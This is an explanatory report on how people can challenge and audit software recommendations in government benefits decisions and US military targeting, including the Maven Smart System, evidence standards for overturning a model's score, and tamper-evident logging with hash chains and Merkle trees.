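# Challenging and auditing machine recommendations in government and military decisions

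## How a machine recommendation becomes a government or military decision

Government agencies and armed forces use software to propose whom to investigate, whose benefits to stop and what to strike. Each proposal is a recommendation, meaning a machine output that suggests an action or a classification, which a person or an office may accept or refuse. A decision-support system is software that analyses, ranks or recommends but does not carry out the action. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation, such as a caseworker in a welfare office or an officer in a targeting cell. In most such systems, the operator or a superior must approve the action before it is carried out.

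That approval protects people only if someone can find out that a recommendation is wrong and stop it, or get the decision reversed later. Researchers call this ability contestability. It depends on the whole pipeline, meaning the chain of data, software, people and approvals from the first input to the action. An objection that is easy to make at one point may be hopeless at the next, so the examples below follow two pipelines from start to finish, one from a benefits agency and one from the US armed forces.

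### From a data match to an appeal

Civil pipelines vary a good deal, but one that looks for overpaid benefits typically runs like this:

1. Software compares the agency's records with those of another body, such as a tax office, and picks out people whose entries disagree.
2. A statistical model gives each case a risk score, an estimate of how likely it is to involve error or fraud, and ranks the cases.
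3. A caseworker opens the cases near the top, looks at the files, and accepts, changes or drops each recommendation.
4. If the caseworker accepts, the agency sends the person a notice of its decision.
5. The person can appeal, usually to the agency first and then to a judge or tribunal.

Mistakes can enter at any stage. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that the record about a person may be wrong, that the rules in the software may not match the law, and that a caseworker may misread an unclear recommendation. A tool that relies on probabilities will get some cases wrong even when it works as intended.

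The person whose benefit, liberty or life depends on the decision often knows best whether the record is right, but enters this pipeline only at step four. This is why Landau and colleagues call notice "an essential prerequisite of contestability" and want it to explain how the agency reached the decision and what a person must present to contest it. An appeal is of little use without that information. Pursuit (2021), the University of Melbourne's research magazine, describes how seven Houston teachers faced this problem. Their employer used an algorithmic performance score to end their contracts, the company behind the score claimed its equations and source code as trade secrets, and the teachers could not work out where their scores had come from.

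### From a target folder to a strike

The military process has more checkpoints, all of them internal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for choosing and striking targets, describes the sequence. Regional commands keep databases of possible targets. When an analyst proposes a new one, such as a radar site, staff open an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal information on it. Once the folder meets a set standard, the site becomes a candidate target.

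The next step, vetting, is optional. A commander can ask the intelligence agencies whether the site is what the folder describes, which makes most sense when a mix-up is likely or the site may also have a civilian use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because it would strain the agencies. An agency can record its doubts, but the Joint Chiefs state that its answer does not restrict the commander's authority to strike.

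Next, a board or similar body validates each candidate target by checking that it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. This check depends on the intelligence in the target's folder, so it must include whether that intelligence is still accurate. The air, land and sea components then nominate validated targets, and the joint force commander approves a single prioritized list. Planners match weapons to targets and estimate the likely harm to civilians, units carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the damage to inform the next round of targeting. A separate no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places. Military lawyers and civil-affairs staff advise throughout the process, but the commander makes the decisions.

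In the doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also caution commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target may make an entire list ineffective. The advice is sensible, but it makes challenges harder, because a staff officer who wants one target struck off may be asking for a good deal of replanning.

A planned air strike takes about 72 hours to go from guidance to execution. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that the prioritized target list is final 36 hours before execution, and that staff have kept it in spreadsheets and slides that end up differing between commands. A target that one headquarters has moved to the no-strike list can remain on another's old copy of the target list. Targets that turn up during operations go through a faster process called dynamic targeting.

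### What the Maven Smart System adds

The main current military example of a decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes the version that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed through a series of exercises. It runs image-recognition algorithms on data from many sensors to help soldiers find and choose targets, then sends strike requests up the chain of command. It can also store damage assessments and map friendly forces, so it covers nearly all of the military pipeline. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes an early step in which objects that the algorithms detect after a satellite pass appear in Maven for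 the entire staff in real time.

Maven identifies objects and also recommends how to strike them. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports an account by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In his account, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target, and generates courses of action that cover the line of attack and the munitions. Klare writes that in late 2024 the system also gained Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which let commanders produce target lists by category and rank them by importance. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic as a supplier and turned to other companies.) Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that once a human approves, the software automatically passes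 the target data and fire orders to artillery units. Approval may therefore be the last point at which anyone using Maven can easily stop the strike.

The claims about Maven's scale come from different kinds of sources. The most famous is that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. This is a researchers' figure, not an official count, and Probasco drew on interviews and a visit to a development exercise. It compares a corps in training with a cell at war. It also compares only their efficiency and not how often either group picked the wrong target, which matters more for contestability.

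The strike totals for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, are official. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the total for the first 24 hours as more than 1,000 targets at a press briefing, transcribed in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) gives the same total, drawn from military fact sheets and statements. CENTCOM, the US command that ran the campaign, gives a total of over 13,000 by 6 April in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

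It is much less clear how many of these targets Maven recommended. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, but "helping" could mean almost anything from finding a target to displaying it on a map. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes a more specific claim from the Washington Post, which unnamed sources told that Maven with Claude "suggested hundreds of targets", with coordinates and a ranking. A newspaper version of the same report, The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), links the tool to the first-day total. But Caine described the opening strikes as the result of months and in some cases years of planning, which suggests that the software did not come up with a thousand new targets in a day.

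Maven's spread is easier to document. At the conference Harper covered, a senior Pentagon official said the system had grown from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps has since widened its access (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the Coast Guard is pursuing the system too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

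A single shared platform should solve the problem of old copies of target lists. But it may also send one outdated record to everyone at once, with fewer people retyping and comparing data by hand who might notice the error. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who generally favor these systems, list a similar risk that staff may check less because they assume the software has already cross-checked everything. They expect this risk but have not measured it.

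### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, so it does not quite belong in the arguments about "killer robots" where it often comes up. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately because criticisms of one kind of military system do not always apply to another. Many of the worries it lists about decision support concern the human user. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it fails to flag.

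The distinction matters here because a decision-support system gives people a chance to object before anyone acts on its recommendation. US commanders put great weight on that chance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in a post quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." That may be true, but a person can make the final decision without having had the time, information or authority to make a different one.

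### What researchers mean by contestability

Most writing on contestability concerns civil systems, and authors do not all mean the same thing by the term. Hirsch and colleagues (2017) defined it as "humans challenging machine predictions". According to *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), they reasoned that models will go on making mistakes, that some mistakes are serious, and that the people in control must be able to step in before a machine's decision takes effect. This approach suits a targeting cell rather well but offers less to the person the prediction is about.

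Almada (2019) argues that human intervention should protect people from flawed predictions. It should begin while designers are still choosing the data and the model, and it should include the people the system will affect. The case for starting early is strong because a later challenge to one decision may leave in place the faulty design choice behind it.

Lyons and colleagues studied what people expect from a process for challenging algorithmic decisions by analysing submissions to a 2019 Australian government consultation. The consultation had proposed that anyone affected by an algorithm should have an efficient way to challenge its use or output. The team's summary in Pursuit reports general support for the principle, but also doubts about its usefulness while nobody could enforce it. Many respondents described a process like existing reviews of human decisions, and some wanted a human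 reviewer. The researchers were less sure that a process designed to catch human errors would catch an algorithm's errors. The study is good evidence of what people who respond to consultations want from an appeal, but not of which appeals work.

Alfrink and colleagues define contestability most broadly, as openness to human intervention throughout a system's life cycle, from design to daily operation. They reviewed research published between 2016 and 2021 and identified five system features, such as explanations and a way to request human review, and six working practices, such as outside oversight. They call the resulting framework preliminary and leave testing to later work, so it is best read as a list of proposals.

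Landau and colleagues treat contestability as a legal matter. They argue that when the US government makes decisions about individuals, due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, often requires a real chance to challenge those decisions. An agency may not give up this requirement for convenience, and it should not use a technique that cannot support a challenge. The challenge also must not be limited to the software's own criteria. If the legal test is "medical necessity", a patient must be able to raise factors that the program never considered. This is the most demanding of the five accounts and the hardest to apply to war, because a targeting cell does not hold hearings for the people it considers as targets.

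Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a recommendation or decision and have it changed if the challenge is good. To cover both government and military decisions, the definition has to be broader than due process and stricter than requiring a human to be present. It excludes a complaints address that nobody with authority reads and an approval button that an operator has no real freedom not to press.

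### Who can challenge, and when

Much of the disagreement between these accounts is about who challenges a recommendation and when. The challenger can be the operator, the affected person, or an overseer (a commander, manager, inspector, court or legislature) that checks the pipeline from above or outside. Each might act before an organisation puts the system into use, before a particular action, or after it.

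| Challenger | Before use | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Tries out the system in pilots or exercises and reports faults | Refuses, changes or delays the recommendation | Reports the error so that others can correct the data or software |
| Overseer | Demands changes, or declines to buy or deploy | Takes the case or target off the list | Investigates, audits or reverses the decision |
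| Affected person | Responds to public notice, takes part in design and testing | Answers a notice before the agency acts | Appeals, sues or seeks redress |

In a benefits agency, all nine cells are possible in principle. In war, most of the bottom row is not. Someone in a building on a target list gets no notice, because notice would defeat many strikes. Caine told reporters that the Iran operation was highly classified to keep "the element of surprise". The law of war requires advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, where circumstances permit, but a warning only lets people leave and doesn't let them contest the strike. They do not know that a folder exists, what it records about their building or whom to tell if it is wrong. They are also unlikely to have had a say in the software's design. Survivors and relatives can still bring a challenge after the strike and may win an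 inquiry or compensation, but they cannot have the strike undone.

Others therefore have to object before the strike on behalf of the people it would hit. The operator may notice that an image does not match the target folder. An intelligence agency may express doubt during vetting, a lawyer or civil-affairs officer may object, and the validation board or the commander may remove the target from the list. An entry on the no-strike list is the closest thing to an objection lodged in advance for the people inside a building, but it depends on current records. According to a preliminary assessment reported by Klare, such records were missing before the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Most of the people who can object work for the force that wants to carry out the strike. Unlike a benefit claimant disputing a decision, they lack first-hand knowledge of the facts and have to get it elsewhere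 before the aircraft leaves.

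## What counts as evidence that a recommendation is wrong

An analyst who doubts a target, or a claimant who disputes a debt, has to give the decision-maker a ground, which is evidence that, if accepted, is a reason to reverse the recommendation. Many true and embarrassing facts about a system are not grounds. For example, knowing that every model makes mistakes doesn't help anyone decide whether this recommendation is a mistake.

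*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives an unusually exact account of which evidence helps show that a recommendation is wrong. Its examples are loans, hiring and exam cheating, but its definitions fit any recommendation made by comparing an estimated probability with a cut-off.

### Wrong about the world, or wrong on the data

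In an invented example, a model estimates how likely a building is to be a military depot from three inputs: the number of heavy trucks that arrive each night, the distance to the nearest barracks, and whether guards stand at the gate. One warehouse receives 14 heavy trucks a night, is 2 km from the nearest barracks, and has guards at its gate. The model's estimate is 0.86, which is above the targeting office's threshold of 0.80, so the software recommends the warehouse as a target.

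Freiesleben and colleagues write x for the inputs, p̂(x) for the model's estimate and τ for the threshold. The office acts only if p̂(x) > τ, so the threshold expresses how much risk of error it accepts. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense if hitting a civilian warehouse is four times as bad as sparing a depot, because at that probability the expected harms of acting and not acting are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1).

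The recommendation may be wrong because the warehouse actually stores flour, or because the data don't justify it. Let p(x) be the true share of depots among all buildings with the same inputs, x. If p(x) is only 0.60, the warehouse should not have passed the threshold, whatever it stores.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively contestable if it misjudges the true state and epistemically contestable if it misjudges what the data warrant. A decision can be wrong in one way but not the other. If 86 in every 100 buildings like the one flagged are depots, the data support treating each one as a depot, even though 14 are civilian. A badly built model can also flag a real depot by luck. Under either test, a challenger holds the office to its own principles, so they don't have to persuade anyone to accept new ones.

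They add two weaker levels, which concern errors in the neighbourhood of the case:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the true state | Decisive facts for which the model had no input |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what the data warrant | Wrong input values, or equally good models that disagree |
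| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly on some similar case | Counterfactual explanations or Anchors, combined with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some similar case | LIME, combined with a sound intuition |

### Why a strange explanation is not enough

The explanation methods in the lower half of the table all vary a model's inputs and record how its output changes. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would flip the result, such as "with 12 trucks instead of 14, the model would not have flagged this building". LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs the model on many made-up cases close to the real one and fits a linear formula to the results, which gives each input a weight for how far it pushes the score up or down. Anchors searches for a short rule, such as "guards and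 more than ten trucks", for which the model almost always makes the same decision in nearby cases that meet the rule.

People can compare a model's outputs with what they already believe. They expect similar cases to get similar results, they expect an increase in certain factors to move a score in only one direction, and they treat some facts as decisive. An output that conflicts with these beliefs suggests that the model is wrong.

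Using a standard set of German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found that their model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight, as if larger loans were safer.

It is tempting to conclude that the refusal was a mistake, but this does not follow. If the two requests deserve the same answer, one of the model's two answers is wrong, and it may be the approval. (The model was a deliberately overgrown decision tree that got 68% of test cases right, in data where 70% of applicants are good risks. Errors somewhere nearby are no surprise.)

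A clash with LIME is even weaker evidence that the decision is wrong. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the true probability is 0.6 and rises with the input, while the model's estimate is 0.8 and falls as the input rises. The model gets both the probability and the direction wrong, but its decision is correct because both probabilities are above the threshold of 0.5. With Anchors, a clash shows that the model decides wrongly on some case covered by both its rule and the human one, but that may not be the case in dispute.

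All this assumes that the intuition is sound, and often it isn't. For example, a bank can have good reason to lend to an 18-year-old but not to a 17-year-old who is the same in every other respect.

This argument concerns the evidence needed to reverse a decision. Getting a decision reviewed should take less. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision, and they define contestability by the lower standard. The 38 extra would surely meet it. For the warehouse, the counterfactual at least shows an analyst that a small error in the truck count would matter, so the count is worth checking first. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers catch more errors with such help.

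Even by the lower standard, Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactuals. Many can be true of the same decision, and an organisation can choose to disclose a harmless one. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. He needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. It would have been no use to tell him that more work experience would also have got him one. The problem is worse when traits matter in combination. A model might reject a Black woman who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or a Black man. With ten yes-or-no traits, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

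Huang and Grote propose letting affected people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, with a case worker to help choose them. The number is limited because someone with enough answers can reconstruct the model or infer private data. Huang and Grote do not test the proposal.

### Grounds that reach the case itself

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the disputed decision. One is disagreement between equally good models, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Developers make some choices arbitrarily, such as the random seed that starts the training. Suppose they train 100 models, varying only these choices, and the models perform about equally well on test data. For the warehouse, 62 models give a score above 0.80 and 38 do not.

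Given the data, 38 of these models are wrong if the warehouse should pass the threshold, and 62 are wrong if it should not. A model drawn at random from this process therefore has at least a 38% chance of misjudging this building. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares, provided the inputs are correct.

That bound can never exceed one half, so it can't establish that a recommendation is more likely wrong than right. It is also the same whether the model in use is among the 62 or the 38. Agreement also proves little, since 100 models trained on the same bad data can all be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues count disagreement among the grounds that can justify reversing a recommendation, but a split like this one looks more like a reason to hold the target back and collect more intelligence.

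The spread of the scores helps decide what to do next. If all 100 scores lie between 0.77 and 0.84, the warehouse is a borderline case. If they range from 0.30 to 0.95, the models have probably learned too little about buildings like it. Freiesleben and colleagues want the comparison models sampled at random and built without regard to the person's own data, which would stop an office from picking models that happen to agree.

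Wrong input values are a simpler ground. Suppose an analyst finds that 11 of the 14 trucks were going to the dairy next door. With the count corrected to 3, the model gives 0.41 and no longer supports the recommendation. A correction from 14 to 13 might give 0.83, and the recommendation would stand. An office will find this ground hard to resist because the challenger accepts the model and disputes only its inputs, so the office would have to doubt its own model to reject the challenge.

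The challenger needs to see the input values, rerun the model with different ones and prove which are correct. That proof requires a record of where the truck count came from. Huang and Grote note that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in the inputs. A mortgage applicant whose debt figure is outdated will notice the error only if the explanation happens to mention debt, so the bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. Nobody can show the people in the warehouse their record and ask them the same question.

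The remaining ground is decisive evidence that the model never received, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. Suppose the truck count is right and the model is sound, so that 86% of buildings with these inputs are depots. An officer then finds the warehouse on an aid agency's list of food stores. Say that 2% of such depots appear on the list, through error or deceit, and 60% of such civilian buildings do. Out of 10,000 buildings with these inputs:

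- 8,600 are depots, and 172 of them are on the list.
- 1,400 are civilian, and 840 of them are on the list.

Only 172 of the 1,012 listed buildings are depots, so the probability drops from 86% to 17%. The software made no mistake with the data it had, but the office should still reverse the recommendation. Much weaker evidence would have been enough, because any feature slightly more than one and a half times as common among the civilian buildings as among the depots would bring the probability below 80%. The challenger only has to show that the case for striking the warehouse no longer meets the office's own standard, not that the warehouse is civilian.

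In practice, nobody is likely to know the 2% and the 60%. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that an office will rarely have a model that includes the new evidence, so the challenger has to argue for how much weight the evidence deserves, and the two sides negotiate. They support this ground with a proof that, with ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. That result holds in general only for a threshold of 0.5. At 0.80, the proof applies instead to a weighted total of expected errors, in which wrongly targeting a warehouse counts four times as much as missing a depot. The office might make more errors with the new evidence because it misses more depots.

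### What a score of 0.9 is worth

An office can't settle a challenge by pointing to the model's track record. Huang and Grote explain that if a model is right 95% of the time, the challenger is claiming to be among the other 5%. Their example is a vegan whom a model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. He has thalassaemia, which tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him.

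A high confidence score may also be offered in defense of a recommendation, but its value as evidence depends on the model's calibration. If a model that identifies depots is calibrated, about 90% of the buildings it scores at about 0.9 are depots. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | p̂ = s) = s for every score s, where p̂ is the model's score and Y = 1 means that the building is a depot. Training does not guarantee calibration. An uncalibrated score may still rank buildings sensibly, but nobody should read it as a probability.

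A model that is well calibrated across all cases can also be poorly calibrated for a particular kind of case. Suppose the model gave 1,000 past buildings a score of about 0.9, and 900 of them were depots, as the score would predict. Of the 950 buildings that stood inland, 880 were depots, or 93%. The other 50 stood in ports, where trucks and guards are normal, and only 20 of those were depots. A score of 0.9 therefore counts heavily against a challenge if the warehouse is inland, but if it is in a port, the record suggests a probability nearer 40%, which is a good reason to reverse the recommendation.

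The two sides can still disagree about which past cases are similar. If they divide the buildings too finely, each group will be too small to support a conclusion. The outcomes may also be missing. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a damage assessment may not establish what a building contained. Without checked outcomes from similar cases, neither side can use the 0.9 as evidence.

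### Operators and claimants

Freiesleben and colleagues built their framework for people facing a bank or a school, who usually can't see the data or run the model. An operator may be able to do both and also request new intelligence. *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* concerns users closer to this position, and the features it lists include explanations and interactive control over automated decisions. But an operator can't produce 100 comparison models on demand. Developers could train those in advance for a small risk model, but doing so for a large language model would be prohibitively expensive.

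Huang and Grote assume that the decision is fully automated, because a person may misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one. Where a person approves the recommendation, as in a benefits agency or a targeting cell, a challenger may therefore have to show what was wrong with the operator's reasoning as well as the model's output. Neither paper tests whether officials reverse their decisions when given these grounds. Freiesleben and colleagues offer proofs and a demonstration on credit data.

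### When the dispute is about the rule

Some disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the probability. A military lawyer might accept 0.86 for the warehouse and still object that the threshold should be 0.95 for a building with people in it. If the lawyer wins, the recommendation is rejected without any new fact about the warehouse. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes about the threshold and about the principle behind the decision.

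These disputes call for a justification, meaning reasons why a decision is acceptable. Explaining how the software produced the decision does not provide those reasons. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues argue in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (2026) that decisions must be justified in the eyes of the people who receive them. In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (2025), Dignum, Michael and colleagues list objections that a challenger might raise, including that a decision is unfair, that the office applied the wrong norm, or that it put something in the wrong category, such as counting adult children as dependants. In the warehouse case, a challenger might similarly dispute whether a building that held ammunition last year still counts as a depot.

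A rival approach can handle such objections because it models the dispute as a set of formal arguments. Henin and Le Métayer built an early system, Algocate, which uses norms to generate evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the idea sound but hard to implement, because someone must first write all the norms in logic and rank the arguments by strength.

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) take a broader view in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, where a challenger can dispute the output, the reasoning behind it or the whole model. They represent information as arguments that attack or support one another, and software works out which conclusions still hold. In their example, a bank has a rule against lending to anyone with a career break. An applicant who took parental leave can challenge the rule itself, and the bank can respond by adding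 an exception. The applicant can do this only if the explanation reveals the rule, so Leofante and colleagues see more use in technical explanations than Freiesleben and colleagues do.

In the warehouse example, the opening argument is that the building is a depot because it has trucks and guards. The aid agency's list attacks that argument, and if nobody answers, the recommendation falls. An intelligence officer then replies that the list is two years old, which defeats the attack and restores the recommendation. If the agency confirms that it renewed the entry last week, the officer's reply fails and the recommendation falls again. The record of this exchange preserves each reason and the answer to it, which a revised probability would not.

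The result depends on which arguments count as stronger. Dignum and colleagues usually rank arguments from perceived facts highest and bare assertions lowest, and leave the rest to the context. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) instead gives arguments numerical strengths and measures how much each attack or support contributes. People can contest a conclusion by changing a starting score or adding an argument. Someone has to choose the starting scores, and in a targeting cell that person would probably work for the force that wants to strike.

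Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that complete systems of this kind still need considerable engineering. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes having a language model draft the arguments while a separate formal solver determines which ones hold, and recalculates when a user adds an objection. This could save much of the work of writing everything out by hand. The solver would not catch drafting errors, because it takes the arguments as given, including any based on the language model's misreading of the target folder.

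## What must be recorded for a challenge to be possible

Nearly every ground for a challenge depends on a log, a time-ordered record of what the system received, what it produced and what people did with the output. For example, an analyst who suspects that the software counted trucks bound for the dairy next door needs to know which trucks it counted, on which nights and from which images. If nobody kept that information, the analyst can't prove the suspicion even if it is correct.

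### What the log should contain

A challenger needs roughly the following:

| Item in the log | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with the source and date of each | Were the facts right, and were they still current? |
| Model version and settings | Which software produced this, and can anyone run it again? |
| Threshold in force at the time | Did the case meet the office's own standard? |
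| Output and score | What did the software recommend, and by how wide a margin? |
| Warnings raised | Had the software or a colleague already flagged a problem? |
| What the screen showed | What could the operator have noticed? |
| Who reviewed the case, and for how long | Did someone with authority have time to check? |
| Action taken | Did the operator accept, change or refuse the recommendation? |
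| Reason given | What did the operator rely on? |
| Outcome | Was the building really a depot, or the debt really owed? |

The threshold is easy to leave out of the record because it rarely changes. Suppose the targeting office lowers it from 0.90 to 0.80 on Monday, and on Tuesday the software recommends the warehouse with a score of 0.86. Unless the record includes the threshold and the date it was set, nobody can tell that the warehouse became a target because the office changed its policy.

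The record also needs a separate entry for what the screen showed. The system may have held a warning that the operator never saw because it was on a second tab. An investigator who has only the system's data will blame the operator for ignoring the warning, when the fault was in the design.

Another office usually reports the outcome weeks later, so someone has to attach it to the original case before anyone can check the model's calibration.

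### Where each piece of data came from

The log must record each input's value and its provenance, meaning where the data came from, its date and how it was handled. For example, the truck count might be recorded as "14 trucks a night, from satellite images taken on 2–4 March, counted by version 3 of a detection algorithm, entered in the target folder on 6 June, not checked by a person since."

This entry has two dates because a record gets a new entry date when staff copy it into a new database, which makes a three-month-old sighting of trucks look like one from last week. A challenger needs the date of the original observation.

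Recording the source of each piece of evidence also lets reviewers detect false confirmation. For example, two reports of guards at a gate are not independent evidence if both came from the same drone flight. In a benefits agency, it is often useful to know how the software matched two records, because a claimant who appears to have hidden a second job may only share a name and birthday with the person who holds it.

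Each correction needs to be linked to the data it corrects. Otherwise someone can record a doubt in one system while the recommendation proceeds in another, as reportedly happened with an analyst's note about the school in Minab.

The main drawback of recording provenance is that a full history of each input would reveal intelligence sources, which agencies guard closely. An agency could show the operator a reference number and a reliability grade and keep the rest for an overseer with the right clearance. The operator would then have to trust the grade, which would make an old or second-hand report harder to spot before the strike.

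### Clicks and judgements

A log can show that an officer pressed "approve" without showing whether the officer actually made the decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that typical logs, which cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors, miss many of the important failures that occur when people and software work together. The paper proposes also recording when authority passes from one party to another, the system's intended and actual roles, where someone exercised oversight, and who was responsible for the final decision. Its two examples, an invented hiring process and a court case about an airline's chatbot, illustrate the scheme but don't show that the extra entries would help a challenger win.

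Companies preparing for the EU's rules tend to offer an organization chart as proof of human oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP wants a named reviewer with defined authority, a trigger for stepping in, a route for escalating the problem, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

Software can measure review time automatically, but the measure is more useful across many cases than in a single one. An officer who opened the warehouse folder at 09:14:02 and approved the strike at 09:14:21 had it open for only 19 seconds, but may have studied the same images the day before. Another officer may have left a folder open for 20 minutes while away from the desk. But a caseworker who approves 300 recommendations in a row at 19 seconds each probably isn't reading the files.

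Requiring people to give a reason should help, but under pressure they will soon type "reviewed, agree" every time. A more specific question, such as "What is the date of the newest image you looked at?", is harder to answer without looking. This would be easy to test.

Keeping these records also puts staff under surveillance. A manager can use review times to set speed targets, or use records of refusals to single out the people who reject recommendations most often. Operators who expect this will refuse less often, which weakens the check the log was meant to document. One safeguard is to release individual timings only to auditors and investigators, not to line managers.

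### How to show that nobody has rewritten the log

People with the right access can edit a log, and after a bad strike or a wrongful debt, they may have a reason to. Organizations usually restrict access or send log entries to a separate machine, but then everyone has to trust whoever runs that machine.

An outsider can use a cryptographic hash function to detect changes to a file. The function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, typically 256 bits, called its hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and for the functions in standard use, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

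A hash chain uses this function to tie each record to everything before it:

1. The software starts from a fixed value, h(0).
2. When the first record arrives, it computes h(1) = H(h(0), record 1).
3. It treats every later record the same way, so that h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i).
4. At set intervals, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the organization, who stores it with the date.
5. A checker later recomputes the whole chain from the records and compares the result with the stored hash.

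Suppose the log has 500 records. After a strike on the warehouse, someone changes the truck count in record 200 from 3 to 14. This changes h(200) and, in turn, every later hash up to h(500), so the final hash no longer matches the copy held outside.

The outside copy is essential because a person who controls the entire log can change record 200 and recompute the 300 hashes after it in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will look consistent. Even with an outside copy, that person can rewrite anything added since the last deposit. A daily deposit may be enough for a benefits agency, but a targeting cell that handles hundreds of targets a day should make deposits much more often.

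To check record 1 against the final hash in a chain of a million records, a checker has to work through all the later records, which may concern other people or other targets. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. The outside party stores the root.

With eight records, proving that record 3 is in the tree takes three further hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The checker hashes record 3, combines it with each of these in turn, and should arrive at the stored root. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. As 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for one record in a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A claimant could check her own record this way without seeing anyone else's. (The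 software should mix a random value into each record before hashing it. Otherwise someone who receives the hash of a short record can guess the contents and test the guess.)

Both methods prove that nobody has altered a record since the outside party received the hash, but they don't prove that the record was true or that every event was logged. If the algorithm counted dairy trucks, the chain preserves the wrong count, and a case that never entered the log leaves no gap in the chain.

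An overseer has to compare the log with records from elsewhere to find missing entries. If a benefits agency's payment system stopped 5,212 payments and the log has entries for only 5,190, the agency has to explain the other 22. A stricter design would prevent the payment system from stopping a benefit without a valid log number, although urgent military action would probably need an exception.

A detailed log is also worth stealing. In a targeting cell, it would reveal future targets, intelligence sources and the software's weaknesses. But the outside party needs only the hashes, so the records themselves can stay on a classified network. At 50 megabytes a case, storage is cheap, since 1,000 cases a day take up about 18 terabytes a year. Raw drone video takes up far more space, so an agency may have to keep only the segments the software used. Keeping a hash of the deleted footage would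 not help, since nobody can recover the footage from it.

### Running the case again

Replay means running the same case through the same software again. Landau and colleagues require that, when a decision is challenged, the same inputs produce the same outputs. The agency therefore has to keep old versions of the system, including the parameters the model learned in training.

If a replay scores the warehouse at 0.71 and the log has 0.86, something in the record is wrong or missing. If the replay gives 0.86 again, the analyst can rerun the model with the corrected truck count, which is usually what a challenger wants. A matching replay doesn't show that the recommendation was right, since a bad model will repeat the same mistake.

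Replay is fairly easy for a small risk model if the agency saves the model file, the settings and the inputs. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's logging rule, also recommends unique identifiers for the training datasets and for each training run, so that developers can reconstruct how they built the model. A challenger needs those records when the complaint is about the training data and not only the case.

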